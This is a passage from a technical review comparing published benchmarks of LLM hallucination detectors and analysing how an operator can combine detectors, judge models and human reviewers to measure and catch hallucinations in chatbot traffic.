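It is also unclear what the winning detector did. The method section describes asking the model to rate each claim in its answer from 1 to 10, which should take one extra pass. Elsewhere, the paper reports five passes and attributes the detector's success to measuring similarity between responses, which would make it another form of self-consistency.

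The zero cost of the entailment methods is misleading too, because the paper describes using a language model to split each answer into claims. Cherif proposes saving money by sending 40% of questions to the entailment model and the rest to the two best detectors, with an estimated AUROC of 0.634. That estimate is the weighted average of the three detectors' AUROCs, but the mixture's actual AUROC could be higher or lower, depending on which answers go to which detector and whether the detectors' scores are on the same scale.

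### Does a ranking hold on another model?

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They compressed two 3-billion-parameter models to 4 bits per parameter, which saves memory but can change the answers. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions without any documents, and the detectors that needed repeated answers used five per question.

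| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Word probabilities | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

Semantic entropy came last on Llama and first on Qwen. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Mittal and Mittal conclude that published rankings don't transfer to small compressed models.

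The audit gives an operator no reason to trust an imported ranking, but it doesn't establish that the ranking reverses. With only four detectors, two random rankings have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The program that labelled the answers accepted only 12 of Llama's 200 and five of Qwen's, so each AUROC depends on how the detector scored those few accepted answers. Within each model, the detectors' confidence intervals overlap widely.

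The word-overlap detector is a useful baseline because it needs no entailment model. However, it takes more computation than the paper sometimes suggests, since it compares the answer with the same five repeated answers that semantic entropy uses.

The labels are again suspect. Mittal and Mittal attribute Llama's 6% accuracy to its small size, but Phillips and colleagues reported 64.2% for the uncompressed model on TriviaQA, using a judge model to label the answers. Compression probably doesn't explain most of that gap. The audit's program accepted an answer only if it matched the reference answer exactly after tidying the text, or shared enough words with it, so it may have rejected many correct answers for being wordy. If the true accuracy was near 64%, more than 100 of the 188 Llama answers labelled as hallucinations were correct.

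On a second dataset, TruthfulQA, a different matching program accepted about 60% of the answers, which the researchers considered implausibly high for such small models. They were right to distrust these labels, which they blamed for AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.59. Bad labels probably contributed, but detectors based on repeated answers could do badly here even with perfect labels if the models repeat the same misconceptions every time.

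### The same detector in different papers

Semantic entropy shows how little a single published score can tell an operator. All the results below are for TriviaQA.

| Study | Model | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Judge model | 0.884 |
| Mittal and Mittal | Llama-3.2-3B, compressed | Word matching | 0.691 |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama-3.1-8B | Judge model | 0.832 |
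| *The Illusion of Progress* | Mistral-7B | Judge model | 0.707 |

The first two rows involve the same underlying model. The first study also used ten repeated answers and the second used five, so compression, labels and sample size could all have contributed to the difference. Chance could have too, since the 95% interval for the 0.691 is 0.50 to 0.86.

Results also vary for semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from hidden states without generating repeated answers. Phillips and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.78 on TriviaQA, depending on the model. For Ministral 8B, the probe scored 0.80 on biomedical questions and 0.54 on medical exam questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that such probes performed close to chance on HaluBench and RAGTruth, but they trained the probes on hidden states from the answer, while Phillips and colleagues used hidden states from the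 question.

### The results side by side

The next table lists the best detector in each comparison. The comparisons used different answers and labels, so scores in different rows don't show which detector is better.

| Study | Task | Best detector | AUROC | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Short factual questions, judge's labels, no example answers | Semantic entropy | 0.76 (Llama), 0.71 (Mistral) | 10 answers plus entailment checks |
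| Phillips and colleagues | Trivia, biomedical and medical questions | Semantic entropy, averaged over four models | 0.83, 0.76 and 0.70 | 10 answers plus entailment checks |
| Cherif | Three question sets together | Self-evaluation | 0.69 | 5 model passes |
| Mittal and Mittal | Trivia, compressed Llama | Word overlap | 0.84 | 5 answers |
| Mittal and Mittal | Trivia, compressed Qwen | Semantic entropy | 0.89 | 5 answers plus entailment checks |
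| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | HaluBench questions | Classifiers trained on hidden states | 0.91 | 0.12 seconds (SAPLMA) or 1.2 seconds (DRIFT) |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Document-based answers (RAGTruth) | None clearly above chance | 0.43 to 0.57 | From milliseconds to 10 extra passes |

SAPLMA would need about 3.4 hours of computing to score the hypothetical service's 100,000 daily answers. DRIFT would need about 34 hours for nearly the same accuracy, so SAPLMA, the older method, is the better choice on this evidence.

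*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work than any of these comparisons. It tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets that include summaries, document-based answers, computer code and calls to software tools. It fully tests four open models and includes selected experiments on models with about 70 billion parameters. The best detector depended on both the task and the model. Access to hidden states raised the best achievable score but didn't reliably improve results. Gathering the evidence for a detector, for example by generating repeated answers, often took more computing than calculating the detector's score.

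*OpenHalDet* leaves refusals out of the scoring, which avoids the problem in *The Illusion of Progress*. It still relies on GPT-4o-mini for every label, even for code, where running the program against tests would give stronger evidence.

### Why the rankings change

The type of error in a test set affects which detector does best, because each detector looks for a different sign of error. A set full of invented court cases, which change from run to run, will favour semantic entropy over a check against current documents, while a set full of fees from an outdated price list will favour the document check.

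*Mycelium* (2026), a study of how hallucination test sets differ, finds that results can also change substantially depending on where annotators draw the boundaries of an error. In the kettle example, a reviewer might mark "at any of our shops" as the hallucination, while a detector highlights "or at any of our shops". A comparison that requires an exact match counts this as a miss, although the detector found the error. *Mycelium* proposes a measure that gives credit when one marked passage contains the other.

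Model size may change a detector's behaviour as well as its accuracy. Cherif suggests that small models often repeat the same misconception when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in many ways, which would make semantic entropy higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Repeated misconceptions are a plausible cause, but varied phrasing should matter less because semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, unless that grouping also failed.

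The share of hallucinations in a test set doesn't systematically change the AUROC, but it does change other common measures. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy had almost the same AUROC for Mistral's answers on SQuAD (0.70) and TriviaQA (0.71), but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.82 on SQuAD and 0.51 on TriviaQA. The main reason is that about 75% of the SQuAD answers were wrong, compared with 35% of the TriviaQA answers, so guessing would have scored about 0.75 and 0.35 on this second measure.

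A detector that ranks answers well can still classify them poorly if its threshold doesn't suit the data. When Cherif tuned thresholds on TruthfulQA and applied them to ARC-Challenge, the mean F1 was 0.06, while flagging every answer would have given 0.05. The F1 was higher on Natural Questions, at 0.82, but flagging every answer there would have given 0.85.

Two detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ in how well they meet an error target. On Qwen3-4B's answers to biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, and a classifier trained to predict correct answers had an AUROC of 0.71. Phillips and colleagues tuned a threshold for each detector so that the system would answer only when the expected error rate was within a target of 5% to 30%. The actual error rate missed the target by an average of 20 percentage points with semantic entropy and 39 with the classifier. They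 used only 150 questions for tuning and 150 for testing, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

### Choosing a detector for live traffic

For short factual questions without supporting documents, semantic entropy is a reasonable first candidate if the operator has the compute to generate several answers to each question. It had the best average in two of the comparisons, and its scores fell less than those of the other detectors when the labels improved. A simple classifier such as SAPLMA is also worth trying if the operator has access to hidden states and enough labelled answers, and it takes far less compute to run. Either method is worth using only if it detects hallucinations better than answer length and word overlap do.

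These studies give little reason to rely on the model's internal state when monitoring document-based chatbots. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* cites an AUROC of 0.87 for AlignScore, a model that checks whether a source supports a text, and a balanced accuracy of 74% to 77% for a detector from the company Vectara. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound answers that pass. If both were 75%, the hypothetical service would catch 1,500 hallucinations a day and raise 24,500 false alarms. A stricter threshold could reduce false alarms but would also lower recall.

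None of the comparisons uses traffic from a live service. Most of their questions stand alone, whereas a customer may refer to something from ten messages earlier. The largest models tested have about 72 billion parameters, and none is a current frontier system. Hallucinations are also far more common in most of the test sets than the 2% in the running example. The exception, ARC-Challenge in *HalluScan*, yielded five hallucinations in total. The studies also don't follow a detector through an update to the model it monitors, so they don't show how long a chosen threshold remains valid.

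An operator can partly fill these gaps by testing detectors on its own model's answers. Measuring an AUROC near 0.75 to within about 0.04 takes roughly 200 hallucinations. At a 2% base rate, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen answers to find that many, which would take about 833 hours at five minutes each. Using hallucinations that one of the detectors has already found would be quicker, but it would bias the test in that detector's favour.

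A quicker test is to set each detector's threshold so that it flags the same number of answers, perhaps 1,000 a day. Reviewers then read a random 200 from each detector's flags without knowing which detector flagged them. If 40 of the first detector's 200 are hallucinated and only 24 of the second's, the first catches about 1.7 times as many hallucinations at that workload. The reading takes 33 hours. The test doesn't measure either detector's recall, because nobody has counted the hallucinations that both missed, but it compares the detectors at thresholds the operator would use. The operator can repeat it whenever the model changes.

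## What is gained by combining detectors with human reviewers?

A detector that makes too many mistakes to block answers by itself can still help choose which answers people read. In the usual design, the detector scores every answer, and reviewers read those with the highest scores or a sample of those above a threshold. They confirm or reject each flag, and the operator later retrains the detector on their labels. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human monitoring as an open question, but part of it can be answered with arithmetic.

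### How many flags are real

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical service can pay for 500 reviews a day, which take about 42 hours at five minutes each. The table compares reviewing a random sample of all answers with using a detector at two different settings. With a detector, reviewers read 500 answers chosen at random from the answers it flags.

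| Setting | Flags a day | Hallucinations flagged | Precision | Found in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, random reading | – | – | – | 10 |
| Loose: recall 80%, false positive rate 10% | 11,400 | 1,600 | 14% | 70 |
| Strict: recall 50%, false positive rate 1% | 1,980 | 1,000 | 51% | 253 |

The strict setting flags fewer hallucinations, but reviewers find 3.6 times as many per hour because it raises only a tenth as many false alarms. The loose setting is worthwhile only if the operator has time for much more reading. Reading all 1,980 strict flags takes 165 hours, or ten minutes per hallucination found. Reading all 11,400 loose flags takes 950 hours, and the extra 600 hallucinations take about 78 minutes each to find. That is still faster than random reading, which takes 250 minutes per hallucination.

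Both settings are optimistic. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, they require AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.95, but many of the detectors in the comparative studies scored nearer 0.75. At 0.75, a false positive rate of 1% would give a recall of only 8.5%, and reviewing 500 random flags would find about 74 hallucinations. Reviewing the 500 highest-scoring responses instead would find about 90. So even a mediocre detector helps reviewers find seven to nine times as many hallucinations as they would by reading the same number of responses without one. But most hallucinations still go unread in every case. With the strict setting, reviewers miss about 1,750 of the day's 2,000.

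### Why the random audit sample must continue

The queue of flagged answers doesn't include the hallucinations the detector misses, which number 1,000 a day with the strict setting. If a faulty price list caused another 1,000 a day that the detector couldn't recognise, the true rate would rise from 2% to 3%, but the queue would look the same.

The operator therefore has to keep auditing a random sample, but can draw it from the unflagged answers because reviewers already read plenty of flagged ones. If reviewers read 300 flagged and 200 unflagged answers, they would find about 152 hallucinations in the flagged group and two in the unflagged group. Each unflagged answer they read represents 490 unflagged answers, so those two hallucinations represent about 1,000 that the detector missed, and its estimated recall is 50%.

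Two cases are too few to estimate recall reliably, and the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 79%. After 30 days, reviewers will have found about 61 missed hallucinations, which narrows the interval to between 44% and 56%. Getting this estimate means finding about 100 fewer hallucinations each day.

### Searching and measuring with one sample

With risk-weighted sampling, an operator can use one sample for both purposes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, which has run daily for over a year. It measures views of content that breaks the site's rules, not hallucinations, but the sampling problem is the same. Each item's weight is

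weight = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵞ + ε)

The exponents v and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε ensures that low-scoring items can still be selected. Suppose a chatbot answer has one reader, γ is 1 and ε is 0.01. A risk score of 0.89 then gives a weight of 0.90, and a score of 0.02 gives 0.03. The riskier answer is 30 times as likely to enter the sample, so it counts for one-thirtieth as much in the estimated rate.

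In production, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but raising γ from 1 to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide. When the researchers severely degraded the risk score, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. A detector can therefore get worse without biasing the estimate, although the operator then needs more labels to get the same precision.

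These results come from Pinterest's own employees, who withhold the actual violation rates. The system also needs 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, which a language model supplies and people check in a random subsample. A service with 500 human reviews a day could use the same weights, but its intervals would be much wider. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes sorting items into groups before weighting them, which gives some protection against badly calibrated scores.

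### Correcting a judge's rate

A judge model that reads every answer produces a precise estimate, but it can be precisely wrong. With 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it makes a true rate of 2% appear as 6.5%. The formula used earlier for reviewers' errors also works here:

true rate = (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which people have to measure. As with reviewers, a small error in the measured false positive rate changes the corrected rate a great deal. If the operator measured the false positive rate as 6% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 0.7%.

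At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate as long as the false positive rate is below about a tenth of it. The judge in the running example has a false positive rate far above that limit. They also treat sudden rises as suspect, because false positives push a low rate upwards. Before anyone accepts a rise as real, the system relabels the same items and experts check those that most influence the estimate.

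### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a few human labels with many automated ones. It measures how much the judge overstates the rate in a random sample that people have also labelled, and subtracts that from the judge's rate for all answers:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate in the sample − reviewers' rate in the sample)

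Suppose reviewers label a random 500 answers and find 12 hallucinations. The judge flagged 10 of those and 30 of the other 488 answers, so it flagged 8.0% of the sample, while the reviewers found hallucinations in 2.4%. Subtracting the difference of 5.6 percentage points from 6.5% gives an estimate of 0.9%.

A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = reviewers' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

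The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all traffic, which suggests that hallucinations are more common in the sample. The tuned version therefore lowers the reviewers' 2.4% slightly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best λ, which is 0.24 for this judge and these sample sizes. The estimate is then 2.4% − 0.24 × 1.5%, or 2.0%.

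The next table compares the methods on this sample. The margins are typical 95% margins for samples of 500, calculated from the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Estimate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.5% | ±0.2, around the wrong value |
| Reviewers alone | 2.4% | ±1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.5% | ±2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.9% | ±2.0 |
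| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.0% | ±1.1 |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than using human reviewers alone. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which their correction beats reviewers alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. A judge that is equally accurate on hallucinated and sound answers must be about 85% accurate when half of the answers are hallucinated, and about 98% accurate when 2% are. On Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough.

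The tuned version reduces the variance by only about 18% compared with reviewers alone, which is equivalent to roughly 110 extra reviews a day. At the earlier rate of $50 an hour, those reviews would cost about $460, while judging all 100,000 answers costs $400 to $1,400. Running the judge on a random 10,000 answers is more sensible because it gives nearly the same gain for a tenth of the price. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would cut the variance almost in half.

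Developers are already building on the method. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search rankings and tests it on a public benchmark and a live comparison of two systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software tool that withholds judge-based statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels, because the method performs poorly with very few. That minimum is much too low for rare hallucinations, because if 2% of answers contain one, a random sample of 15 answers will include none about three times in four.

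### Old labels and new models

Reusing one labeled sample for months can hide a rise in the hallucination rate. Suppose the old sample matched the traffic exactly, with 2% of answers hallucinated and 6.5% flagged by the judge, and the true rate then rises to 4%. The judge now flags 8.0% of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives 4%, as long as the judge's recall and false positive rate haven't changed. Plain prediction-powered inference gives 3.5%. The tuned version, which is the most precise method when labels are fresh, gives only 2.4% and so nearly misses the rise. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

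Its assumption can fail too, particularly when the operator changes the chatbot's model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports Youden's J for several judges, which is a judge's recall minus its false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one and 0.75 for the judge in the running example. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of the two models, applying the judge's error rates for one model's answers to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. An operator that switches models should therefore label some of the new model's answers before trusting any corrected rate.

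### The mental-health chatbot study

Human expertise can also be built into the detector. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tried this on mental-health chatbot responses in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. Their dataset has 4,418 pairs of a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, of which 87 (1.97%) contain a hallucination, almost the same rate as in the running example. A separate set of 3,368 pairs covers omissions, such as failing to give a suicidal user a crisis hotline.

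The annotators included clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers. Three people from different groups labelled each response, and a senior expert resolved any disagreement. One recurring hallucination was a false claim to be human, such as "As a licensed mental health professional, I'd be happy to share some information".

The researchers then used expert knowledge to choose what the detector should check. A language model rates each response on five aspects: whether it contradicts itself, whether the people and things it names seem real, whether its claims are accurate, how much it hedges, and whether its tone suits a professional setting. These ratings produce 15 numbers, and a judge model adds two overall scores. A conventional classifier learns from the human labels how to weight them all. Nobody reviews live answers in this design, so it tests the value of human labels and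 expertise in building a detector, not of a review queue.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.093 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.936 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.15 |
| SAC3 (consistency across rephrased questions and models) | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text statistics such as length and hedging words | 0.672 | 0.691 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
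| Expert-informed features and classifier | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.717 |

GPT-4o-mini found only 9.3% of the hallucinations. According to the paper, SAC3 classified every response as sound, so it caught no hallucinations, but an operator who looked only at its accuracy of 86% to 90% would have chosen it.

The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the F1 of 0.717 was achieved under realistic imbalance. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation (training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest, in turn) with balanced sampling. The accuracy, precision and recall of the expert-informed method are consistent only if about half the test responses were hallucinated. On such a test, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.67. The scores for GPT-5 imply a test set with about 4% hallucinations, so the table doesn't compare the methods under the same conditions.

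On a balanced test, the published figures correspond to a false positive rate of about 20%. In the running example, the expert-informed method would catch about 1,350 hallucinations and raise some 20,000 false alarms a day, for a precision of 6% and an F1 of about 0.12. Reviewers who read 500 of its flags at random would find about 31 hallucinations, three times as many as in 500 random outputs. They could probably find more by reading the flags with the highest scores. GPT-4o-mini might be the better choice for a short queue despite its low recall, because it raised no false alarms in the test. But the test was too small to rule out a false positive rate of 3%, and at that rate GPT-4o-mini would lose this advantage.

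It is also unclear how much the expertise contributed. Text statistics alone came within 0.06 of the expert-informed F1, and many of the paper's F1 scores varied by 0.1 or more between folds. A simpler method, which prompted Llama-3.3-70B for a single probability of hallucination and combined it with basic text statistics in a classifier, did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.727. This method still learned from the human labels, so the study is stronger evidence for collecting labels than for designing features by hand.

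The comparison with people is also weak. Of 233 recruits, the researchers kept only the 55 with an F1 of at least 0.2, who averaged 0.536. Some of the others scored zero because their samples contained no hallucinations, which suggests that hallucinations were much rarer in the samples people reviewed than in those given to the classifier.

The paper reports an F1 of 0.849 on a public set of 994 mental-health conversations as evidence that the method transfers. However, the researchers appear to have trained and tested a new classifier within that set. This shows that the method can work on other data, but a transfer test would have applied the classifier trained on the first set without retraining it. An operator should therefore expect to collect its own labels.

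### Do reviewers defer to the detector?

Reviewers already tend to accept plausible text, and a detector's verdict can give them another reason not to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in ten experiments on fact-checking AI-written sentences. When raters saw the AI assistant's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only search results and selected evidence avoided this. An operator can therefore show reviewers the relevant passage of the returns policy but hide the score. The study also found that dividing the work by the AI's confidence gave better accuracy than either the AI or the people alone.

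Even when reviewers can't see the score, their judgement is also affected by how common hallucinations are in the queue. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

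If the same happens with text, reviewers should miss fewer hallucinations in a flagged queue, where half the answers are hallucinated under the strict setting. But they may miss more in a separate audit sample, where only 1% are hallucinated, and the operator would then overestimate the detector's recall. Mixing the 300 flagged and 200 unflagged answers into one unmarked queue would raise the overall share of hallucinated answers to about 31%.

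Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of these images when half the practice images, on which they received feedback, showed cancerous cells. Planting hallucinations in a review queue could similarly help reviewers miss fewer real ones. Both studies used images of cells, so the size of the effect for chatbot answers is unknown.

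### What happens when the queue overflows?

With the loose setting and 500 reviews a day, 10,900 flags go unread daily. After a week the backlog is 76,300, or 153 days of work. If reviewers start with the oldest flags, they will soon be checking answers that customers acted on long ago. It is better to let unread flags expire and to record how many do.

The operator can also raise the threshold each morning so that the detector flags exactly 500 answers. This keeps the workload steady, but the queue will still contain 500 answers if the hallucination rate doubles. To notice such a rise, the operator should also count how many answers exceed a fixed threshold, even if nobody reads most of them.

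### Can retraining make a detector narrower?

Suppose the day's hallucinations are 1,000 invented links and 1,000 outdated fees, and the detector flags 90% of the links but only 10% of the fees. Its recall is 50%, but nine in ten of the hallucinations in the review queue are links. Retraining on this queue mainly improves the detector's ability to catch links, which it already does well.

The damage is worse if the operator treats unflagged answers as sound. The training data then contain 100 outdated fees labelled as hallucinations and 900 labelled as sound, so the new detector learns to ignore outdated fees and will put even fewer of them in the next queue. In the cell-image study, too, the quality of people's labels carried over to the models trained on them.

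The random audit sample is the main protection against the detector's blind spots. Of the 61 hallucinations missed by the detector that reviewers find in a month, about 55 will involve outdated fees, which is enough to reveal the blind spot and begin correcting it. The operator should add these cases to the training data, weight them more heavily to reflect how many others they represent, and leave unread answers unlabelled. It should also reserve some audit labels for testing, because a test made only of flagged answers would contain almost none of the errors that the old detector missed.
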